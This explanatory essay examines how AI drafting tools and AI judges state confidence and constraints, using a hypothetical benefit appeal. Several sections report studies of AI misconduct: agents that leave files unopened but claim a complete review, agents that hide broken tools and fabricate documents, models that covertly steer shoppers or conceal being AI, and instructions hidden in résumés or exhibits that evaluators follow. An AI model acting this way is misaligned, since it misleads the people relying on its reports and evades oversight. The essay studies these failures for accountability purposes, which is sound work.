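| 7 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 8 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 9 | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| 10 | 65% | No | 0.4225 |

The tool's average confidence is 83 per cent, but only 70 per cent of the drafts are right, so it is overconfident by 13 percentage points.

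To measure discrimination, we can pair each of the seven right drafts with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right draft has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, and the two tie in 5. Counting each tie as half gives 14.5 ÷ 21, or 0.69. A tool that assigned its percentages at random would score about 0.5, and one that always gave right drafts higher confidence than wrong ones would score 1.

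The last column leads to the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. With p for the stated confidence, and o equal to 1 if the draft is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score over n drafts is:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

The squared errors add up to 2.1, so the score is 0.21. A perfect score is zero, and a tool that always gave a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.25.

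A second tool that wrote "70 per cent" on all ten drafts would also score 0.21, because (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21. Its figures are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which files to examine, whereas the first tool is overconfident but ranks the files. An agency that compared only Brier scores would think the two equally good.

The first tool is also easier to fix. Subtracting 13 points from every figure lowers its Brier score to 0.193 and leaves the ranking unchanged, while no arithmetic on the second tool's figures can produce a ranking. But the right amount to subtract may differ between housing and unemployment appeals. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that several earlier studies of AI judges' confidence did not test whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

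Ten drafts are far too few to assess the tool's calibration. Even with 100 drafts, each given an 80 per cent chance of being right, the share that turned out right would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the agency could not tell a well-calibrated tool from one that is right 75 per cent of the time.

### Rerunning the judge in a wargame

On questions of judgement, even experienced referees may not agree on the correct answers, but a researcher can still test whether an evaluator's judgements are consistent. Daniel Epstein, who founded a consultancy that designs and runs wargames, did this for AI judges in *Thumb on the scale*.

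The game was about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and what investigators could prove afterwards. Over nine games, scripted players took 378 actions, each with stated odds of success and arguments for and against. An adjudicator turned these into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept every die roll and changed only how the adjudicator set the target:

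- Fixed rules: the player's stated odds set the target, and the balance of arguments adjusts the roll.
- Anchored judge: an AI starts from the rules and may adjust the result within bounds, with a reason.
- Free judge: an AI sets the target from its own view of the action.
- Panel: four AIs from four developers each rule as a free judge would, and the median decides.

In one example, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success. The rules set the target at (100 − 60) ÷ 5 + 1, or 9, and added 2 to the roll. The die showed 10, for a total of 12, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a free judge, set the target at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same 10 failed.

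Some weeks later, Epstein had two of the models judge the same actions again. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed.

| Judge | Anchored | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Anchored judges, who started from a given number, varied less than free judges, as expected, but the difference was strikingly large. Both had the same information. Replacing one developer's model with the other's changed the result by only about 3 points more than rerunning the same model did, and that figure is uncertain because there were only nine games. A provider may also have altered a model between the two runs.

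The panel's outcomes differed from those of the fixed rules on 40 actions, but the total number of successes rose by only 8, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. If a new drafting tool changed claimants' outcomes in the same way, an agency that tracked only its overall refusal rate would miss most of the changes.

The panel members could also abstain by giving a confidence below 0.4 to show that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The lowest confidence was 0.56 and the average was 0.76. Nobody can say that 0.76 was too high without right answers to compare the rulings with, but the option to abstain gave readers no warning because no judge used it.

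Epstein had predicted that rulings would be fragile when panel members disagreed widely. Outcomes differed from the rulebook's in 9.1 per cent of cases where the members were close together and 10.5 per cent where they were furthest apart, and the correlation was 0.02. This is weaker evidence about stability than it sounds, because Epstein never reran the panel, and a ruling that departs from the rulebook could still be stable.

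The experiment measures stability, not correctness, because nobody ruled on the same actions by hand and the game had no right answers to check against. The fixed rules gave the same result every time, but that result could have been wrong. Dunn's agency could make its tool more stable by instructing it that undated messages prove nothing, whether or not that is true.

### Judges whose confidence does give a warning

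Results are more encouraging for Jev, a model that returns a probability with each verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when Jev judged the same set of chemistry answers five times, between 2.9 and 3.3 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once, depending on how the question was asked. Every change was on an answer where Jev's average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

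*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had Jev choose among four candidate answers to each of 100 prompts, with the answers shown in four different orders. Its choice changed with the order on 13 prompts, and its average confidence was below 0.56 on all 13. An agency could send low-confidence rulings to a person and accept the rest without review.

The figures for Jev measure how often it changed its own verdicts, while those for Epstein's panel measure how often it departed from a rulebook, which may explain much of the difference. Repeating an identical request is also a weak test of a judge. Jev changed none of its decisions in 96 repeated requests but changed 4 of 48 when the researchers reworded the grading criteria. An agency that reruns its tool should therefore also reword the instructions.

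How often verdicts change also depends on what the judge has to decide. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared answers from two closely matched models and found that 21.2 per cent of the judge's outcomes changed even though everything else stayed the same. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the question was much narrower. An AI agent had not checked every file it was supposed to, and Claude Opus 4.8 had to say whether the agent's report admitted this, left it out or claimed that every file had been checked. Over eight runs, it gave the same verdict each time on 705 of 774 reports. In 43 of the other 69, its verdicts were split between leaving the gap out and claiming full coverage, which are hard to tell apart.

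In Dunn's appeal, the question "Does the resignation letter mention childcare?" should get the same answer on every run, but the answer to "Did she have good cause?" may vary. A tool that gave a confidence figure for each finding would let the referee see which one was unstable.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) lists three usual ways to get a confidence figure from a model, which are to ask for it, count how often the model repeats its answer, or read the probability it assigns to the word stating its verdict. Counting repeats takes more computation and can be just as overconfident. The paper adds a harder test, in which someone challenges the verdict once and then keeps pressing. All the models tested changed their verdicts at substantial rates. A judge that gives way to any objection is a poor evaluator, as is one that ignores a good objection, so the agency should challenge both right and wrong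 drafts and compare how often the model gives way on each.

Agreement among several models does not guarantee accuracy either. In one test, a panel of AI judges predicted which of two versions of a product would do better with customers, using 109 past comparisons. The panel was unanimous on 33 and right on 75.8 per cent of those. Always picking the second version would have been right on 93.9 per cent of the same 33. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) treats the result as inconclusive because the sample was small, but warns that a unanimous panel may be expressing one shared assumption many times.

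### The eight-item statement

The adjudication statement that Epstein proposes for AI-judged results has eight items:

1. The method: how far the judge may depart from the written criteria, and whether it may abstain.
2. The judge: model version, settings and software.
3. The criteria in full, and the order in which the judge saw the items.
4. Agreement between judges or, for a single judge, the effect of switching to another developer's model.
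5. How much of the final score, or of its variation, is due to the judge.
6. The human audit, including who did it.
7. The number of graded items behind each main conclusion.
8. The share of rulings that change when the same judge grades the same items again.

The eighth item requires one extra run, and an evaluator should have the rest in its records. The seventh is more useful than it may seem. One of the exercise's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed for every judge that Epstein ran a second time. Another was based on 190 rulings and changed in only one of the nine games, on one repeat. If an agency announces that its tool treats warehouse workers fairly, the public should know whether that claim is based on 15 appeals or 1,900.

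None of the eight items on the list covers whether the judge's confidence is calibrated. The human audit comes closest, but a supplier could complete every item for a tool that writes "95 per cent" on every draft. For adjudication, a ninth item should give the number of drafts in each confidence band and the share that turned out to be right.

Completing the statement also takes discipline. Epstein's own statement reports no human audit and no record of the models' exact versions or temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is.

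### Models that guess

Before a model can state its confidence accurately, it has to decline to answer when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in several fields, including law. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent.

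At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 50 per cent at maximum effort. Later that month, the firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

A model can know more than another and still guess more often when it doesn't know the answer. The benchmark's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 and Opus scored 48. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, while Opus got about 65 right and 17 wrong. An agency with staff to research the unanswered questions would probably prefer Carbon, but the choice is harder if nobody would do that research.

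Models have improved. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the lowest rate it found was 28 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. The later rate of 59 per cent may not mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions in October.

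These tests measure recall, but they are still relevant to a drafting tool, which is given the case file and also needs knowledge of the law. The invented rulings in the Quebec arbitration award look like the same kind of guess.

### Training a model to state its confidence

If training rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones no more than "I don't know", a model does best by always guessing. The benchmark's overall score removes that incentive by adding a point for a right answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer and giving zero for declining. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it should answer only when p is above 50 per cent. If a wrong answer lost three points, the threshold would rise to 75 per cent.

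Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, went further and rewarded the confidence figure itself. After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a confidence q. With o equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is:

Reward = o − (q − o)²

The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore lowers the model's expected reward. An honest model's expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p, so the model still gains from finding the answer most likely to be right.

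In their experiments, this training substantially improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on types of question it had not covered. Ordinary training for right answers made calibration worse.

The method requires known correct answers. Maths problems have them, but for benefit appeals an agency would probably use its referees' past decisions, and a model trained on those would learn how likely a referee was to agree with it. If past referees had wrongly disbelieved warehouse workers, the model could refuse Dunn's appeal with 90 per cent confidence and be wrong about her, even though its confidence perfectly matched the past decisions. The agency would do better to train on a smaller set of appeals that experienced referees had carefully decided again.

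### What readers take from it

Calibrated confidence does not help readers if the text around it gives a different impression. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with how often the model was right and with the probability it had assigned internally to each answer.

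People usually overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra text neither made the answers more accurate nor helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers were explicitly worded as uncertain, improved both people's calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

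This fits the earlier evidence on over-reliance and offers a simple remedy. If Dunn's draft has a page of confident prose with "80 per cent" at the bottom, the referee will probably be influenced more by the prose than by the number. The doubt belongs in the sentence about whether she warned her supervisor. But Steyvers' team could use the model's internal probability, and if that probability is poor, wording that matches it will only convey the error more clearly.

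### How people express doubt in rulings

Courts already deal with uncertainty by using a standard of proof, which sets how sure the decision-maker must be. A civil claim usually has to be more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A ruling that meets the standard reads the same whether the judge was barely persuaded or certain, and a defendant who loses a civil case pays the same damages whether the judge thought the claim was 51 or 99 per cent likely to be true.

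The burden of proof hides doubt in a similar way. If Dunn has to prove good cause, a referee who cannot decide whether to believe her or the supervisor must rule against her. The letter will say that she "did not establish" that she gave a warning. Dunn will probably take this as an accusation of lying, although a lawyer would understand that the question was open.

It also makes "80 per cent confident that refusal is correct" ambiguous. The figure could mean that she probably gave no warning, or that the file probably doesn't prove she gave one. If the phone company later dates her message to the week before she resigned, the first claim is wrong, but the second may still have been right when the referee signed. An agency has to choose one meaning before it can score such confidence figures.

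Appeal courts disclose uncertainty more openly through dissenting opinions, in which judges who disagree with the majority publish their reasons for the opposite result. When the US Supreme Court divided five to four over the census question, any reader could see that four experienced judges had studied the same record as the majority and rejected the outcome. Unlike a percentage, a dissent also shows where the majority's reasoning is weakest.

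The split in a court's vote does not give the probability that its decision is correct. In a 5–4 decision, the five judges in the majority might each be 55 per cent sure while the four dissenters are certain, or the reverse. Judges who agree unanimously may all be making the same mistake, as a panel of models can. A referee who decides alone has no colleagues to dissent, so there is no vote split to indicate uncertainty.

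The Court of Justice of the European Union keeps disagreement among its judges secret. It issues one judgment with no dissents and no record of the vote, partly to protect judges from governments that could refuse to reappoint them. Germany, by contrast, has allowed its constitutional judges to publish dissents since 1970. A language model doesn't need this protection, so this argument for secrecy doesn't justify hiding how its answers to the same question differed across separate runs.

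When asked, the judges in Liu's robbery experiment put a number on their confidence, and the average was much lower than the tone of most judgments suggests. Human grading can be even less certain. *BenGER* (2026), which compares AI and human grading of German legal answers, found an average gap of about 24 points between the highest and lowest marks that blind reviewers gave the same answer. One AI judge's marks had a standard deviation of only 3.45 points across three runs. These are different measures, as the paper notes, and a fairer comparison would be between the model and one reviewer who marked the same answer three times. But a student whose mark came from a single reviewer would not have known how much it depended on the choice of reviewer.

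### Whether stated doubt undermines the decision

The usual objection to stating doubt is that the losing party will use it. If Dunn's letter says her case was close, her lawyer will quote those words in the appeal. The agency will hear more appeals, the winners will wait longer for a final answer, and people may wonder why an official who wasn't sure took their money. The public also has an interest in ending disputes, even when some rulings are wrong.

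Accurate confidence figures in refusal letters would help people judge their chances on appeal, so the same number of hearings would correct more mistakes. Suppose 100 refusals are made at 60 per cent confidence and 100 at 95 per cent. If the figures are accurate, 40 of the first group are wrong and 5 of the second. Suppose also that people within each group appeal regardless of merit, and that every wrong refusal that reaches a hearing is corrected. If letters without figures led half of each group to appeal, the 100 hearings would correct 22.5 mistakes on average. If letters with figures led 80 people from the first group and 20 from the second to appeal, the 100 hearings would correct 33.

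A decision is final mainly because of deadlines and the limited grounds for overturning it, and admitting doubt changes neither. A court that defers to a referee on credibility still defers when the referee found it hard to decide which witnesses to believe.

The objection is much stronger as a prediction about behaviour. If referees who admit doubt get more appeals, and managers hold those appeals against them, referees will soon write "95 per cent" on every decision. A supplier whose contract depends on few appeals has the same motive to tune its tool to report high confidence. The figures would then be worse than none, because they would reassure people without showing how reliable a decision is.

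An agency can avoid some of this by separating the two uses of stated uncertainty. Dunn's letter should say in plain words which finding was hardest to make and what evidence could change it, since she needs that to decide whether to appeal. The agency can put the percentages in a record that her lawyer and a reviewing court may request, and score them each year against reopened cases. Managers should judge referees and tools by that score, not by the number of appeals. Under the Brier rule, a referee who is 60 per cent sure gets the best expected score by writing 60.

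## Whether stated constraints can be checked

Constraints are the easiest part of a candid statement to verify, provided somebody checks the records they often leave, such as prompts, policies, timetables and lists of opened documents. An agency can check the timestamps in its case software to find out whether a referee really had only ten minutes for Ruth Dunn's file, but it has to rehear hundreds of appeals to find out whether the referee's confidence figures are accurate. An evaluator's own account of its constraints is much less dependable than the records, particularly when the evaluator is a language model.

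### Four kinds of constraint

Suppose the drafting tool's prompt includes an instruction, seen only by the agency's staff, to treat undated messages as unproven. The constraints on Dunn's appeal then fall into four kinds.

| Kind of constraint | AI system that drafts | Referee who signs | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules and policies | The good-cause rule, as the agency's manual sets it out | The statute and the agency's earlier rulings | The published text and its date |
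| Instructions from whoever deploys the evaluator | "Treat undated messages as unproven" | A manager's email asking for twelve decisions a day | The full prompt; the email |
| Information it did not see or could not verify | Two inaudible passages of testimony; the date of the message | The recording, which the referee did not replay | A log of opened files |
| Limits of time, tools or authority | No access to the recording or to the phone company | Ten minutes, and no power to waive the rule | Software settings; timestamps; the statute |

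Dunn can read the statute and argue that the referee misread it, but she can't challenge a line in a prompt that she has never seen. If that line is in the prompt, the tool would have written much the same about anyone's undated message, even though the draft's sentence about hers reads like a judgement on the evidence. A referee who knew this would have a good reason to look at the message personally. Where officials have discretion, a rigid instruction could also break the rule against fettering it.

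A lack of information and a lack of time need different remedies. Dunn can ask her phone company for the date, but only the agency can give its referees more than ten minutes.

### The secret detention policy

Human officials followed hidden instructions before language models did. From at least 1991, the British government had a published policy of presuming that foreign prisoners should be released while it arranged to deport them. Then, according to the New Law Journal, the press revealed that more than 1,000 foreign nationals had gone free without anyone considering them for deportation. After this bad publicity, the Home Secretary adopted an unpublished policy in April 2006 that banned nearly all releases, and officials applied it until September 2008.

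Walumba Lumba, a Congolese citizen serving four years for wounding, was due for release in June 2006, but the Home Office kept him in detention for almost 56 months. He and another former prisoner sued. In *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), all nine UK Supreme Court justices held that the Home Secretary could have a policy on detention, but could not lawfully keep a secret policy that contradicted the published one and banned nearly all releases.

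Officials could lawfully have detained both men under the published policy anyway. Three justices thought this defeated the claim of false imprisonment, but the other six held that it affected only the damages, which the court set at £1. If British judges treated Dunn's case the same way, the secret line about undated messages would be unlawful even if a referee without it would also have refused her. She might gain little from winning, though, and £1 in damages would do little to deter an agency.

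Better statements of reasons would not have exposed the policy. The New Law Journal reports that Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, found "clear evidence" that superiors had directed caseworkers to conceal the true reason for detention. A duty to state constraints would have fallen on the same caseworkers, working under the same superiors. For such a duty to work, someone outside the chain of command must be able to demand the internal instructions and compare them with the published ones.

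### Hidden prompts

Whoever deploys a language model can put standing instructions before the user's text, and the user normally doesn't see them. Asking the model is a poor way to find out what they are, because they may include an instruction to keep them hidden. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether conversational systems disclose that they are AI. When their instructions told them not to, every text system disclosed it less than 1.5 per cent of the time.

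Hidden aims can also affect people who don't notice them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models steered shoppers to sponsored products 61.2 per cent of the time when free to persuade openly and 40.7 per cent when they had to hide what they were doing. Even the lower rate was about double the rate when the products were only placed favourably. The models relied more on underselling the alternatives than on praising the sponsored products. A drafting tool secretly instructed to hold down spending could do the same to Dunn without writing anything false, by giving the supervisor's denial a paragraph and her message half a sentence.

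Showing people a chatbot's instructions can reduce its influence on their views. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide that aim. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying it was AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when people saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

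The label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew that they were talking to a machine. Dunn's referee would likewise learn nothing from being told that AI wrote the draft, but might act differently after reading the line about undated messages. The experiment concerned political persuasion, so the size of the effect may differ for officials. It also used the chatbot's real instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a deployer could misreport its instructions, and conclude that such disclosures should be binding and auditable.

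Auditors can check an AI's stated constraints against its instructions, because software can save the complete prompt with every draft. The saved prompt shows what an instruction was, but to find out whether it affected the draft, an engineer has to delete it and rerun the same file many times. Tendencies that the model acquired in training, such as a general distrust of screenshots, do not appear in the prompt.

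### Instructions and influences inside the file

The parties can plant instructions too. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) put leading instructions inside résumés and found that three of four AI evaluators frequently followed them when the system had no protection. In another test, a message falsely attributed to the "authorized policy administrator" contained an instruction to shortlist a candidate. Checking the sender's role and marking genuine requests made evaluators follow such messages less often, and GPT-OSS-120B then followed none of them.

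An employer could hide a similar instruction in an exhibit in Dunn's appeal, perhaps in white text on a white page. A referee looking at the printed page would see nothing wrong, so the agency's record should contain each exhibit exactly as the model received it.

Most influences in a file are not instructions, and models are less likely to record these influences in their reasoning when they come from documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions along with signs of the user's leanings, placed either in the user's message or, word for word, in a document that a software tool returned. When an answer followed those leanings, they checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to do so.

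Every model recorded the decision less often when the signs came through the tool than through the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's leanings from raw emails or notes than when they could read a summary. Warning them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. A benefits file consists mostly of raw documents, so tests that put the hint in the user's message probably overstate how candid a drafting tool will be in use.

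### What the evaluator read

An AI agent's claims about what it read should be the easiest to check, since software can log every file it opens. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* compared such logs with what agents reported. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed collections of files such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers planted defects for the agents to find and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

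| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 68 per cent of the runs, even though seeing a single line counted as opening a file. Four-fifths of the reports on these incomplete reviews were misleading. The share was highest for GPT-5.6 Luna, at 96 per cent.

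The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the review of proofs, where defects were harder to find. Their reports were still safer to use because the reader knew that work remained. A referee who reads "I did not open exhibits 6 to 9" can open them, but would have no reason to if the report read "I reviewed the full file".

These rates should not be applied directly to Dunn's appeal, because the researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough review and her file is probably much shorter. Checking the logs for opened files is also not enough to confirm a full review. Among runs in which the agent opened every file, 17.8 per cent covered less than half of the lines. Most models opened more files when they had to share the work with helper agents, but when a review was still incomplete, the report did not disclose the gap at least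 83 per cent of the time.

Agents also hide obstacles. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks with problems such as broken tools and missing files. The agents guessed, simulated results, concealed the problem and fabricated documents. Prompts meant to prevent this had only a limited effect, and strict output formats made it much more frequent. An agency whose template demands a finding on every exhibit should therefore at least allow the answer "could not open".

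The agency's software can use the log to list the documents the model opened and attach that list to the draft, which would be better than asking the model what it read. The same software could record that the referee had the transcript open for four minutes and never played the recording. Neither log measures attention, but a judge can draw an inference about it from a very short time, as Australian judges did when a minister spent 43 minutes on two people's cases.

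### A tax judge who disclosed his use of AI

In August 2025, Judge Christopher McNall ended a ruling by explaining how he had used AI to produce it. The case, the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), concerned eleven tax appeals worth about £15 million. The taxpayers wanted documents from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, and McNall granted part of their request.

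McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the parties' documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He thought the case suited this approach because he could decide it on written submissions, without having to assess any witness's honesty. Dunn's appeal would not be suitable by those criteria.

McNall chose to disclose this, though he noted that judges have no general obligation to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The guidance that senior judges issued in April 2025 required judges who used AI to use a private tool, to keep case documents confidential. According to McGurk's *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, the guidance also advises judges to tell litigants that they are responsible for AI-generated material they submit.

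Only parts of McNall's statement can be checked. If the judges' platform keeps their prompts, a reviewer could confirm that he asked for summaries and did no legal research there. No record could confirm that the judgement in the ruling was "entirely mine", as he put it. He cited a higher tribunal's principle that a fair reading of a decision must make clear that the judge exercised independent judgement. That requirement protects against careless copying, but a language model can write a paragraph that appears to weigh both sides.

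The dispute was about whether to believe such a statement. HMRC had gone through nine boxes, disclosed 417 documents and said it had made every reasonable effort to find the tax returns and forms in question. But the taxpayers had eight documents for 2002 that were not on HMRC's list. McNall ordered HMRC to search again and, for anything it no longer had, to say when it last held the document and what became of it. HMRC's lawyers had explained that the papers had moved between many offices, and McNall replied that this was not evidence. An agency could apply the same standard to a drafting tool's report that it has read the whole file.

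### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. It covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it, so having a referee sign the drafts would not exempt a department. Departments must publish an impact assessment before using a system, document the system's decisions and, for all but the lowest-risk systems, explain a refusal to the person affected. The government must also keep the right to test a supplier's software and to let outsiders audit it, whereas the European ruling on Dun & Bradstreet leaves disputes over trade secrets to an authority or court.

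The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the Directive in June 2025 to make systems more transparent and strengthen testing. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), had proposed that refusal letters explain the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it, and that departments record each time a person overrode the system. These proposals come close to what Dunn needs, though an agency could comply without mentioning the ten minutes or the recording nobody replayed. The draft also dropped the duty to release source code that the government owns.

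The department completes the impact assessment itself, and the score determines which safeguards apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80 per cent on the second set can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score.

Suppose a drafting tool scores 90 points for risk, or 53 per cent of the maximum. This puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department claims 62 points for its safeguards, the risk score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts the tool at Level II. A few generous answers about audit trails and consultations could therefore allow it to make final decisions without a person.

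The treatment of unknown answers is worse. The instructions tell departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer. This is suitably cautious for a question about safeguards, but for a question about risk, not knowing the answer makes the system look safer. Publishing the answers provides some protection, because outsiders can dispute them and departments should be ready to supply evidence on request.

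### A structured record for each decision

A record for each decision would give outsiders more to check than an assessment of the system as a whole. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* gives an example of such a record from a hospital system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The record contains the claim that the patient is at elevated risk and the evidence for it, such as a rising heart rate and a high lactate level. It also includes a confidence of 0.87, a caveat that the immune markers conflict, the screening rules, and the version of the hospital's protocol.

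A clinician can compare the lactate level with the laboratory's report in seconds. An empty "evidence" field is also easier to notice than a gap in a well-written paragraph. For Dunn's appeal, the record would need two more fields, one for the deployer's instructions and one for what the system did not see.

| Field | Entry for Dunn | Who or what should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Refuse, for lack of good cause | The model |
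| Evidence | Resignation letter, supervisor's testimony, undated message | The model, with links that the software checks |
| Uncertainty | 80 per cent; weakest on whether she warned her employer | The model, with its past accuracy at 80 per cent |
| Governing rule | The good-cause rule in force when she resigned | The software |
| Instructions | The full prompt, including the line on undated messages | The software |
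| Not seen | The recording; two passages of testimony | The software, from its log |

The last column matters most. If the model fills in every row, the record is just more generated text, with the same weaknesses as the reports on unopened files. Epstein's adjudication statement avoids some of these weaknesses by having the people who run an AI judge report on it, but it covers a whole set of rulings, and Dunn could not learn from it what was missing from her own file.

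The blueprint would also make later changes to records detectable. For each event, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry, and stores it in a ledger that auditors can check. This proves that an entry is unchanged but not that it was true when written, so an agent's false claim to have read every exhibit would pass this check. The ledger would be more useful against a secret policy like the Home Office's, because the system also records which policy was active at each decision. Officials would have had to log the unpublished policy, falsify the entry or work outside the system, and any of these would have left evidence for investigators.

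### Gaming, confidentiality, security and boilerplate

Agencies often object that disclosure helps cheats. HMRC used this argument when a Mr Elsbury asked whether it had used AI to reject claims for research and development tax credits. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) explains that he suspected it had because the rejection letters were so alike. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny using AI, and the Information Commissioner's Office agreed that an answer might help fraudulent claimants. In August 2025, a tribunal overruled them both, finding that the public interest in transparency outweighed HMRC's objections.

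The tribunal was right to be unimpressed, since a fraudster learns very little from hearing that AI is in use. The objection is stronger against disclosing the details of a test. If the agency published the signs its tool uses to recognise forged screenshots, forgers would remove them. But if it published the line about undated messages, claimants would get the dates, and referees would have better evidence. For each instruction, an agency can ask whether people who know about it will comply honestly or fake compliance.

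Confidentiality justifies limiting who sees a record, but not failing to keep one. Dunn's file contains details of her children and her finances, so the full log should go to her, her lawyer and a reviewing court. Secrecy about AI can also put confidential material at risk. Some tax claims in Elsbury's field involve defence technology, and he worried that HMRC staff might be entering details into public chatbots, according to ACCA's *Landmark ruling goes against HMRC*. Nobody outside HMRC could rule this out while it refused to answer.

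Publishing the complete prompt could also help someone write an exhibit that manipulates the tool. The agency could instead give the prompt to an independent auditor and publish every instruction that affects who gets paid. The auditor would have to confirm that the published list is complete, or Dunn would again depend on the agency's account of itself.

The most likely failure is that stated constraints become boilerplate. A lawyer will soon write a paragraph saying that the system relies on the information provided and may contain errors, and the agency will attach it to every letter. The paragraph would be true and easy to verify, but few people would read it. In the chatbot experiment, 29.5 per cent of the people who saw no AI label remembered seeing one, which suggests that people pay little attention to routine notices.

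Dunn's letter should therefore mention only the constraints that could have changed her result: the missing date, the instruction about undated messages and the two inaudible passages. The rest can stay in the record. But the ten minutes could have changed any of the twelve decisions the referee made that day, so they would belong in all twelve letters and would soon become boilerplate. The agency could instead publish how long its referees spend on each file and what share of their decisions turn out to be wrong when it reopens a random sample.
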